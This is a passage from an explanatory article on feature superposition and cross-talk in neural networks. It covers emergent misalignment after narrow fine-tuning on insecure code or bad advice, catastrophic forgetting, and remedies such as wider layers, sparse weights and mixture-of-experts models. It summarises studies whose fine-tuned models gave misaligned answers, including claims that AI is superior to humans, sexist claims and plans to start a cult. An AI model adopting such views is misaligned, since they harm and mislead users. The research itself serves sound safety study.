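A threshold in a later layer can hide such a change. Suppose the layer outputs only the amount by which a readout exceeds 0.5, and fine-tuning adds 0.3 to a harmful feature's readout. If the readout on a prompt was 0.1, it rises to 0.4 and the output stays at 0. If it was 0.4, it rises to 0.7 and the output becomes 0.2. A fine-tuned model can therefore look unchanged on most prompts and misbehave on a few. If the increase builds steadily during training, its effect may also appear suddenly.

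The network could avoid the side effect if the push left out the part along w_j, but it would be trained to do so only if a false reading of j increased the loss on the new data. A narrow data set may contain no inputs where a false reading of j does this.

### Emergent misalignment

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues reported that language models fine-tuned to write insecure code also gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. Some answers included claims that AI is superior to humans or that women are biologically inferior to men. Betley's team called this effect emergent misalignment. Researchers later produced it by fine-tuning models on other narrow data, such as bad medical advice and risky financial advice.

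*Understanding Emergent Misalignment via Feature Superposition Geometry* (Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues, 2026) proposes that overlap causes the spread. Its gradient calculation gives the same relation as above, in which strengthening a target feature also strengthens nearby harmful features in proportion to their similarity to it. The paper tests the idea on five open models: Gemma-2 with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters, Llama-3.1 8B and gpt-oss 20B.

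The training data came in pairs, one harmful and one normal. One pair was insecure and secure code. For example, an insecure program might give every user full access to a file, while the secure version lets only the owner read it. For the Gemma models, the data also included incorrect and correct advice about health, careers and the law.

After fine-tuning, the researchers asked each model eight open questions, such as how to make money quickly or what it would do as ruler of the world. GPT-4o scored the answers from 0 to 100 for coherence and for alignment with human values. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored at least 50 for coherence and at most 30 for alignment. One such answer, from Gemma-2 2B, included plans to abolish taxes and start a cult.

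### Distances between harmful features

Minegishi and colleagues looked for the relevant features in existing sparse autoencoders. They followed each code example with a request to classify it as insecure or secure, then kept the 100 features whose activity at the last token correlated most strongly with the correct label. They selected 100 "toxic" features by comparing texts with very high and very low toxicity scores. They then averaged the highest cosine similarities between the feature directions in each group and the toxic directions.

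In every model family, the features for insecure code were closer to the toxic features than the features for secure code were. In Gemma-2 2B, all three kinds of bad advice gave the same result, and the difference appeared in nearly every layer. Changes during fine-tuning also fitted the hypothesis. On the eight test questions, the hidden states of Gemma-2 2B quickly became more similar to the insecure-code and toxic features, while their similarity to the secure-code features stayed flat or fell. The number of misaligned answers rose over the same period.

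The way the researchers selected features may explain part of the difference. Asking the model to classify a program makes it evaluate the program, so the features that correlate with "insecure" may include a general one for bad or harmful content, which would lie near toxic features. If a feature appears in both lists, its similarity of 1 with itself also raises the average, even without any overlap between different features.

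It is also unclear how well the toxic features represent misalignment. The output tokens they promote are mostly swear words, but the researchers' published examples of misaligned answers contain no swearing and are about power, money and the roles of women and men. A feature for abusive language may well be related to these topics, but it is distinct from them.

### Filtering the training data

If closeness to toxic features causes the spread, removing the training examples closest to those features should reduce it. Minegishi and colleagues started with a mixture of secure and insecure code and removed the half whose hidden states were most similar to the toxic directions. They compared this with removing half of the examples at random. For the smaller model, they also compared it with asking a language model to identify dangerous code.

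The table shows the number of misaligned answers after fine-tuning. For Gemma-2 2B, it also shows the perplexity on insecure code. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a text, and a perfect score is 1.

| Training data | Misaligned answers, 2B | Perplexity, 2B | Misaligned answers, 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full mixture | 87 | 1.705 | 62 |
| Half removed at random | 84 | 1.766 | 53 |
| Filtered by a language model | 59 | 1.820 | not tested |
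| Half nearest to toxic features removed | 57 | 1.760 | 27 |

The filter reduced misaligned answers by 34.5% in the smaller model and by 56% in the larger one, far more than random removal did. But it beat the language model's judgement by only two answers. Counts of this size can easily vary by seven or eight by chance, so the experiment does not show that geometry is the better guide to which examples cause misalignment.

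The perplexity results are more favourable to the geometric filter. After geometric filtering, the 2B model predicted insecure code about as well as it did after random removal. If the filter had worked simply by discarding most of the insecure programs, perplexity would probably have risen more, as it did with the language model's filter. The geometric filter therefore seems to have removed examples that contributed more than others to the spread.

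But those examples may not necessarily contribute through overlap. The similarity between a hidden state and a toxic direction includes both signal and cross-talk. An example can score highly because the model represents it as harmful, or because its other features happen to overlap with the toxic direction. The filter removes both kinds, so it cannot show which kind matters.

### Accident or generalisation

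Minegishi and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence is mostly correlational. They did not move features closer together or further apart to see whether misalignment changed. Even if such an experiment confirmed that overlap causes misalignment to spread, the overlap might reflect a real similarity between the concepts. Insecure code and bad medical advice, for example, both harm the people who rely on them.

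The researchers suggest that the model stores harmful concepts near one another because they often occur together in the text used for its original training. In a related finding, models fine-tuned to choose bold options later describe themselves as bold, which the researchers suggest may be because texts about bold choices often contain the word "bold". Associations that come from the data in this way are not accidental.

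Limited width could still contribute, since the toy models of Elhage and colleagues placed features that often occur together close to one another only when space was short. If overlap explains the spread, fine-tuning should therefore spread less in a wider layer trained on the same data. A more direct test would be to find a harmless feature that overlaps with a harmful one unrelated in meaning, fine-tune a model on the harmless feature and check for harmful answers. The tests described earlier for distinguishing accidental overlap from overlap due to related meaning could help to choose the pair.

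*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), by Miles Wang and colleagues, offers the main rival explanation. It attributes the effect to features that represent personas, the kinds of character a model can imitate. A person who gives reckless medical advice probably gives bad advice on other subjects too. A model could therefore predict the narrow training data better by adopting a reckless persona, which would then influence its answers to every question.

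The two explanations are partly compatible, since a persona feature also has a direction and can overlap with others. In the persona account, strengthening the harmful feature helps the model fit the fine-tuning data, so the gradient acts on that feature directly. In the overlap account, the harmful feature gets stronger only because its direction is close to that of a useful one. Researchers could test this by holding the harmful feature fixed during fine-tuning and measuring the loss on the narrow task. A higher loss than in ordinary fine-tuning would support the persona account, provided that the intervention doesn't affect the useful features.

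### A shared direction and a nearly orthogonal one

Different kinds of harmful training data seem to affect a common direction in a model's activations. In *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment*, Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned versions of the chat model Qwen2.5-14B on narrow sets of harmful advice. In each layer, they subtracted the average activations during aligned answers from those during misaligned answers. When they added the resulting direction to a middle layer of the original chat model, up to 50% of its answers became misaligned.

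Removing the direction from every layer had the opposite effect, reducing the share of misaligned answers from 11.25% to 1% in a model fine-tuned on bad medical advice. Removing the same direction from a model fine-tuned on dangerous advice about extreme sports reduced the share from 20.2% to 4.5%. The researchers infer that the direction already exists in the chat model and that fine-tuning uses it. These results fit the persona account well, but they would also fit overlap if all the harmful data sets activate features near the same direction.

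A further experiment shows that closeness within a layer is not the whole explanation. Soligo and colleagues fine-tuned the model with a single rank-1 adapter, the smallest possible version of a common method that leaves the original weights fixed and trains small additions to them. The adapter adds

⟨a, x⟩ b

to the output of a layer. The vector a determines which inputs it responds to, and b is the direction in which it pushes the hidden state. This has the same form as the update derived above, with a in place of the training input and b in place of the feature direction.

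The adapter made the model broadly misaligned, but its direction b was nearly orthogonal to the main misalignment direction in the same layer. Their cosine similarity was 0.04, compared with about 0.014 typically for random directions in a layer with 5,000 dimensions. A push of length 1 along b would therefore raise the readout of the main direction by only 0.04.

Removing this small shared component from b reduced misalignment by 30%, although it barely changed the length of b. The push along b may be strong enough for even 4% of it to have an effect. Most of the misalignment remained, so b must also cause misalignment through other directions.

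The effects of the two directions became more alike in later layers. The changes in later activations from adding b and from adding the main direction reached a cosine similarity of 0.42, much higher than for random vectors. Soligo and colleagues suggest that nonlinear layers turn different added vectors into similar changes, though they describe this as initial evidence. A map of distances between features in one layer, such as the one Minegishi and colleagues produced, can therefore omit connections that form later in the network.

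The researchers also studied a model with nine rank-1 adapters, trained on bad medical advice. They used the adapters' activity to classify its answers, which suggested that six adapters were involved in general misalignment and two in medical misalignment. They then changed the strength of each group:

| Adapters | Misaligned answers | Medical content |
|---|---|---|
| Six general adapters strengthened | 52% | No harmful answers about medicine |
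| Two medical adapters strengthened | 75% | 7.7% of answers were medically misaligned |
| Medical adapters strengthened, general ones reversed | 13% | 30% of answers discussed medicine |

The model has separate adapters for general misalignment, which would have no obvious explanation if that misalignment were only a side effect of learning to give bad medical advice. The experiment does not rule out side effects, because most of the misaligned answers from the two medical adapters were not about medicine. Overall, the evidence fits generalisation between related kinds of harm better than it fits an accident of how the model stores features.

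### Lost abilities

Fine-tuning can also damage abilities that the new data do not involve, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. *Unifying and Beyond the Theory of Pervasive Capability Degradation in LLM Post-training* (Chen, Zhu and Wang, 2026) argues that narrow data can make a model merge features it had kept apart. In varied text, two sparse features rarely occur together, so the model benefits from giving them separate, nearly orthogonal directions. If they almost always occur together in the fine-tuning data, a single direction can represent both, and it causes less cross-talk with the remaining features than two would.

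Suppose features a and b have orthogonal directions w_a and w_b, and fine-tuning merges them into (w_a + w_b)/√2. When only a is active, with value 1, the merged representation gives ½(w_a + w_b). The model now represents both features at half strength, even though b is absent. If one unit of b adds 4 to the logit of some wrong token, this false half unit adds 2. That changes the most likely token only if the correct token led the wrong one by less than 2, so rare or uncertain predictions should be affected first.

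The theory takes its loss from toy models that reconstruct their features, and it assumes that each feature has its own virtual row of weights. Neither assumption describes a real language model exactly. Chen and colleagues also designed a training loss that limits changes in the gaps between logits. In tests on three model families and 14 fine-tuning tasks, the loss preserved general abilities better than representative earlier methods. This supports the theory only indirectly, because such a loss would also prevent harmful changes unrelated to merged features.

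A simpler model shows which features are at risk when a network learns one task after another. Masip, van de Ven and colleagues (2026), in *Putting a Face to Forgetting*, consider a layer whose output is ŷ = ⟨v, h⟩, where v is a readout vector trained for the current task. Training on squared error changes each feature direction on average by

Δw_i = −η E[(ŷ − y) f_i] v

where y is the correct output. If feature i is never active in the new task, f_i is 0 and its direction does not move, however much it overlaps with others. Overlap alone therefore causes no forgetting in this model. Features that are active but irrelevant to the new task do move, because errors on the task push them along v.

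This protection depends on each feature direction having its own parameters, but in a deep network, an update for one feature can change how another is computed. When Masip and colleagues added more layers, they found some forgetting even between tasks with separate features. Weight decay can also shrink features that the new task doesn't use.

In one experiment, a model with 80 features in 20 dimensions learned five tasks in sequence. Forgetting was measured as the average share of its original performance that the model lost on earlier tasks, so 1 means complete loss. Forgetting was close to zero when each task had separate features. When every task activated the same features, it was 0.21 if the features had the same role in each task, 0.33 if their roles were opposite and 0.36 if their roles were unrelated.

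Much of this loss came from readouts that no longer matched the features. When the roles stayed the same, the feature directions grew longer and the old readouts overestimated the features' values, but a linear probe could still recover nearly all the information. When the roles were opposite, the directions also grew longer, but the probe's performance fell too, by 0.16, so overlap had caused a loss that adjusting the readout could not fully repair. Training had rearranged the directions, and cross-talk that used to cancel in the old readout no longer did.

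Wasilewski, Woźniak and colleagues (2026), in *Sparsity, Superposition, and Forgetting*, found that the effect of overlap depends on how strongly a network represents a feature. They generated artificial data from 50 known features and compressed them into as few as five dimensions. They then trained networks on a series of tasks with separate features, while still including some examples from earlier tasks. They measured the length of each feature direction and its overlap with the others, then fitted an equation to describe how that length changed over time.

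Features that were both weak and heavily overlapping had the largest loss in the length of their directions. For strong features, overlap made little difference, and more overlap sometimes went with a slight gain. Sparser features overlapped more but also tended to have longer directions, so more overlap did not always mean more forgetting. The fitted equations varied between runs, although Wasilewski and colleagues report that the main pattern was stable. They measured length rather than accuracy, and a direction can keep its length while turning away from the readout a later layer uses.

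Overlap also makes it more harmful for a feature's vector to shrink. If the vector shrinks to half its length, a later layer could compensate by doubling its readout of that feature. But this also doubles the interference from every feature that overlaps with it, so the compensation works perfectly only if there is no cross-talk.

In an image classifier, how much overlap mattered depended on the training set-up. Masip and colleagues trained a small vision transformer on CIFAR-10, two classes at a time. They tracked its features with a crosscoder, a kind of sparse autoencoder that learns one shared dictionary for several versions of a network. When each pair of classes had its own output layer, accuracy on earlier pairs fell and the direction vectors of important features became shorter, but the overlap between those features hardly changed. Rebuilding the output layers to match the current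 vectors restored accuracy on the first pair of classes but improved it only slightly on the others.

When all ten classes shared one output layer, the directions shrank less and overlap increased more. Masip and colleagues conclude that overlap is a problem in this set-up, but treat their results as preliminary. The crosscoder had only 192 entries for a layer with 128 dimensions, so it may have missed many of the features that shared the space.

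## What reduces cross-talk, and what it costs

The most direct way to reduce cross-talk is to make a layer wider, since doubling the width halves the mean squared overlap between random directions. Developers can also make features share fewer neurons, or remove most of the connections between neurons. Each method has a drawback, usually that it requires more computation or reduces the number of features the network can store.

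### Wider layers

In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) studied how width affects the loss in a version of Elhage and colleagues' toy model with up to 10,240 features, some much more common than others. They controlled the amount of superposition through weight decay. With ordinary weight decay, the network stored only the most common features. When they instead pushed the feature vectors towards length 1, the network stored all the features along overlapping directions.

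When the network stored few features, most of the loss came from the ones it ignored, so the benefit of extra width depended on how common those features were. When it stored all of them, most of the loss came from overlaps between them. A false reading adds its square to the loss, and the mean squared overlap at width m is about 1/m, so the loss should also fall as 1/m. The trained networks followed this rule for many distributions of feature frequency. The loss fell faster only if a few features were far more common than the rest.

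To test the rule on real models, Liu and colleagues used four families of open language models (OPT, GPT-2, Qwen and Pythia) with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. They treated each token as a feature and its row in the output matrix as the feature direction. The mean squared overlap between these rows was roughly proportional to 1/m. They also fitted the models' losses with the formula

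L = C/m^a + L_0

where L_0 is the part that does not depend on width. The fitted exponent a was 0.91 ± 0.04, close to the predicted value of 1. At 0.91, doubling the width removes about 47% of the part that depends on width, compared with 50% if the exponent were exactly 1.

The match is good, but it is only indirect evidence that cross-talk causes the loss. Random directions would also have a mean squared overlap of 1/m, and the output matrix is only the last step of the model. Shi and colleagues caution that these measurements do not show what causes the loss in the rest of the network. Wider models in these families also tend to have more layers. Liu and colleagues say that limited depth probably contributes to the loss, and suggest that its contribution may fall at a similar rate.

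Wider models also need many more parameters. In the Chinchilla models, which DeepMind trained to study scaling, the number of parameters grew roughly as the width to the power of 2.52, partly because the wider models were also deeper. At that rate, doubling the width takes about 5.7 times as many parameters.

A wider model may also use some of its extra dimensions to store more features, which can reduce cross-talk on ordinary inputs but make the model more vulnerable to an attacker who can change every feature. In the toy networks with strong superposition, the number of features with long vectors and small overlaps grew roughly as m²/2, so doubling the width quadrupled it. Suppose a layer with 1,000 dimensions and 10,000 evenly spread features grows to 2,000 dimensions and 40,000 features. The typical overlap falls from 0.030 to 0.022, and the typical cross-talk from 30 active features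 falls from 0.16 to 0.12. But the number of features per dimension rises from 10 to 20, so by the earlier formula for attacks, the most that a change of length r can add to a readout rises from 3.2r to 4.5r.

Reducing superposition to limit cross-talk would probably raise the loss unless the network is also made wider. Among the toy networks of the same width, those with more superposition had a lower loss. Liu and colleagues suggest the opposite approach, encouraging superposition so that smaller models can match larger ones.

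### Splitting neurons

A network can gain neurons without gaining nonzero weights. In *Expand Neurons, Not Parameters*, Kong, Subramanian and colleagues (2025) trained a small network, then replaced each neuron with two or four new ones that divided its inputs between them. Each new neuron also needed its own output weights, so they deleted the smallest weights in the network to keep the number of nonzero weights the same. They then gave the split network and the original the same extra training.

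Their first task used logical formulas made of clauses, each with four variables of its own. A formula is true if all four variables in at least one clause are true, so each clause is a feature the network needs to detect. With eight clauses and eight neurons, the original network reached 78.7% accuracy. Splitting each neuron in two raised this to 99.4% when the researchers kept each clause's variables together, and to 88.7% when they divided the inputs at random.

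Kong and colleagues explain the gain by counting collisions, cases in which one neuron receives all the variables of two clauses. A random two-way split reduces the expected number of collisions to about 1/128 of the original, but it can also separate variables in the same clause. For eight neurons and 32 variables, about 40% of clauses should have no neuron that receives all four of their variables. This may be why the random split did worse, although the output layer can still combine partial signals from several neurons.

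The researchers then trained image classifiers on the clothing pictures of FashionMNIST and on CLIP's activations for three sets of photographs:

| Images | Neurons per hidden layer before the split | Accuracy without the split | Accuracy after a random split |
|---|---|---|---|
| FashionMNIST | 3 | 63.5% | 79.8% |
| FashionMNIST | 10 | 85.2% | 86.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | 4 | 32.7% | 51.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | 128 | 79.2% | 79.3% |
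| ImageNet-100 | 3 | 38.5% | 60.3% |
| ImageNet-100 | 16 | 88.6% | 89.2% |
| ImageNet-1k | 6 | 13.0% | 13.9% |
| ImageNet-1k | 16 | 46.9% | 47.0% |

The gains were largest in the narrowest networks, except on ImageNet-1k, where they were always small. They also grew with the number of classes. With ten neurons on CIFAR-100, a random split added 0.8 percentage points when there were 40 classes and 5.9 when there were 100. One would expect this if the split helps by reducing competition for neurons.

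Some of the gain may come simply from having more neurons. If only four neurons feed 100 classes, the class scores can vary in only four independent ways, and adding neurons removes this limit even if features still share them. Kong and colleagues controlled for this by testing networks with the same numbers of neurons and nonzero weights, but without the rule that the new neurons must have separate inputs. These networks generally performed worse, so separating the inputs does seem to help.

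Internal measurements supported the same conclusion, but less convincingly. For eight clauses and eight original neurons, the total capacity of the features rose from 3.9 to about 7, and the average cosine similarity between neurons fell from 0.29 to 0.15–0.17. The method guarantees part of this improvement, because neurons that share no inputs have orthogonal weight vectors, and a layer with more neurons has more capacity to divide among features.

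The split network has more activations to compute, and current hardware may not process its scattered weights any faster. Kong and colleagues tested only small networks and describe the method as a proof of concept. They measured accuracy and overlap, which does not show how many of the corrected errors were false associations and how many were features the original network had missed.

### Training with most weights at zero

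Turner and colleagues found that they could delete many of a finished model's virtual weights with little effect on the loss. But deleting weights does not change how the model arranged its features during training. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) therefore kept most weights at zero while training language models on Python code. After each training step, they set all but the largest entries of every weight matrix to zero. They gradually reduced the share of weights allowed to be nonzero over the first half of training, down to about one in 1,000 in the sparsest models.

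Sparse weights should reduce unwanted connections between features. For example, suppose a layer has 2,048 dimensions, and each feature writes to four of them and each later feature reads from four, all chosen at random. The chance that an earlier feature and a later one share a dimension is below 1%, so more than 99% of the virtual weights through this layer are exactly zero. If features wrote to and read from every dimension, almost none of the virtual weights would be exactly zero. Sparse weights also discourage spreading a feature over many dimensions, because each dimension requires another nonzero weight.

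The models also had a table with a separate parameter for each pair of current and next token, so the sparse weights did not have to store common pairs. Training can correct a direct link between two tokens in this table without changing any other entry. The table is practical for these models because their 2,048 tokens form about 4.2 million pairs. For Llama 3's vocabulary, it would need over 16 billion entries.

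To measure how tangled the models were, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks, such as deciding whether a string of text should end with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit, or set of connected parts, that could still do the task with everything else frozen at its average activation. When sparse and dense models had the same loss on ordinary code, the circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in the dense models, whose weights are mostly nonzero. The circuit for quotation marks had nine connections. One neuron detected opening quotation marks, another distinguished single from double ones, and an attention head copied the result to the end of the string.

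Gao and colleagues estimate that weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as equally capable dense ones, mainly because modern chips are built to multiply dense matrices. Making a model sparser while keeping its total size fixed also increases its loss. A larger model can make up for this, but the researchers have not managed to go beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits easy to understand. Some superposition also remains, with concepts often spread over several parts that have other functions too. The researchers suggest that a small amount of superposition may be useful to a model.

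The remaining weights seem easier to understand individually. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights have an individual explanation, unlike the weights of the dense models tested. But a weight that is easy to explain can still make the model worse.

A sparse model can also make false associations that have little to do with cross-talk. One circuit that Gao and colleagues studied estimates how deeply a list is nested by averaging a signal from opening brackets over the preceding text. An unmatched bracket in a code comment raises this average, so the model closes a simple list as if it were nested. The researchers predicted this mistake from the circuit. Better separation between features would not prevent it, because the circuit uses the wrong method for counting brackets.

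### Circuits that misrepresent the model

Small circuits are good evidence of less cross-talk only if they work the way the full model does. Drori (2026), in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, tested this on two-layer models trained on simple stories. The sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense one on two of three tasks, and results on the third were mixed. The circuits looked easy to understand, but several tests suggested that they did not always match what the full model did.

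In one task, the model had to continue a sentence about a named person with "he" or "she". Drori changed the correct answers to nonsensical ones, "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. Pruning still found a circuit that was right more than 95% of the time, though it needed about 30 nodes (neurons or similar small parts), compared with about ten for the original task. The model had no reason to learn the nonsense task, so pruning must have assembled this behaviour from parts that normally do something else.

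Some parts also worked differently once the rest of the model was gone. One node responded positively to male names in the full model but negatively to female names in the circuit. One attention head focused on the name in the full model, but in the circuit it spread its attention evenly over all the words, which worked because only names produced a strong signal.

The circuits could also fail on new sentences. In a third experiment, Drori searched for circuits using only sentences about a man and a woman, where the correct pronoun was the one for the first person mentioned. A circuit could therefore succeed by choosing the opposite gender to the second person. This shortcut gives the wrong pronoun when both people have the same gender, but the full model chose correctly in 81% of such sentences, so it was not relying on the shortcut alone. Of 100 searches, 77 found a circuit that did well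 on the original sentences, but many of these circuits used only the shortcut and failed on the same-gender sentences.

These results matter for cross-talk because deleting a node also deletes its interference. A commenter on the post points out that pruning can remove nodes whose effects cancel out, leaving a small circuit that gives the right answers for the wrong reasons. A circuit may therefore look cleaner than the model it came from. The commenter suggests a stricter test, in which the circuit must still work no matter which deleted nodes an adversary restores.

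Drori blames the pruning method and does not conclude that sparse training fails. Drori set deleted nodes to zero, while Gao and colleagues froze them at their average values, which Drori now thinks may give more faithful circuits. Gao and colleagues also found that removing a circuit from the full model badly damaged the model's performance on the task, so the circuits contain parts that the model needs. Those parts may still do something different in the full model. The 16-fold difference in size is weaker evidence than it first appears.

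### Mixture-of-experts models

A mixture-of-experts model contains several smaller networks, called experts, and a router that chooses a few of them for each token. Many large language models use this design because it lets them have many parameters without using all of them on every token. Elhage and colleagues predicted that such models would have less superposition. If the router sends two features to different experts and only one expert runs at a time, the features cannot interfere inside the experts.

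In *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts*, Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson (2025) tested this by extending the toy model. In a small example with 20 features, a dense network with six dimensions represented ten, while three two-dimensional experts represented eight in total. Some of the experts' features still overlapped, but only with others in the same expert.

They then compared a dense network that had 100 features and 20 dimensions with three mixtures that divided the same 20 dimensions between 4, 10 or 20 experts. At each level of sparsity, the dense network stored the most features per dimension, and the mixtures stored fewer as the number of experts rose. The dense network also had the lowest loss, although the gap narrowed with more experts. The mixtures mostly avoided cross-talk by storing fewer features, so they had less overlap but also lacked information that the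 dense network kept.

The comparison between the mixtures may exaggerate the effect. The measure of features per dimension weights each expert by its average share of the router's output, and these shares add up to 1. It then divides by the number of active experts, which was one, two and five in the three mixtures. If Chaudhari and colleagues calculated it this way, the mixture with five active experts would score a fifth as much as a mixture with the same weights and one active expert. This does not affect the comparison between the dense network and the mixture with one active expert, which still supports the prediction.

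*The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) provides some evidence from real language models too. It tested how well a single neuron could identify a concept. Single neurons inside experts often did almost as well as larger groups of neurons, while single neurons in dense models did much worse. The paper interprets this as a sign of less superposition. But the experts' features might just line up better with single neurons without overlapping any less, as in the earlier rotation example.

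Experts also leave much of the network unchanged because they usually replace only the MLPs. All experts still read from and write to the same main layer, where features from different experts can overlap. Direct links between tokens, such as the one from "IN" to "utions", do not pass through the experts. Gao and colleagues are interested in combining experts with sparse weights, which would also limit connections through the main layer.

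### Cleaner internals and better behaviour

These methods work on different causes of cross-talk, and their costs vary widely:

| Method | What it changes | Main cost | What researchers measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wider layers | More room for features | About 5.7 times the parameters for twice the width in the Chinchilla models | Loss, and overlap in the output matrix |
| Split neurons | Less sharing of neurons | More activations, and scattered weights that are slow on current chips | Accuracy and overlap in small networks |
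| Sparse weights | Fewer connections | 100 to 1,000 times the computation | Size of circuits |
| Mixture of experts | Less sharing between experts | Fewer stored features and higher loss in the toy model | Features per dimension, and concept detection by single neurons |

None of these studies counted accidental associations in a model's behaviour. Lower loss or higher accuracy does not show that a model has fewer of them, because associations from rare features or to implausible tokens barely affect either measure. Adversarial training and filtering fine-tuning data have changed how models behave, but in large models it is unclear whether they work by reducing cross-talk.

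A better test would compare a dense model and a less crowded one trained on the same text to the same loss. Researchers could choose token pairs that the training text does not support, put the first token into many unusual contexts, and measure how often it raises the probability of the second. They could check all 4.2 million pairs in the vocabulary that Gao and colleagues used. They would also need to rule out flawed methods such as the bracket counter as the cause, since these can produce false associations in either model.

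Sparse models may also help researchers find interference in existing dense models. Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside a dense one, with small networks called bridges that translate activations between the two at every layer. They then changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated that change into the dense model. This made the dense model much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quotation mark. The effect was weaker in a second test, on the punctuation at the end of lines of code. If the translation becomes accurate enough, researchers could look for links in the dense model that have no counterpart in the sparse one. Gao and colleagues propose using bridges to study interference weights, but have so far tried bridges only on small models and simple tasks.
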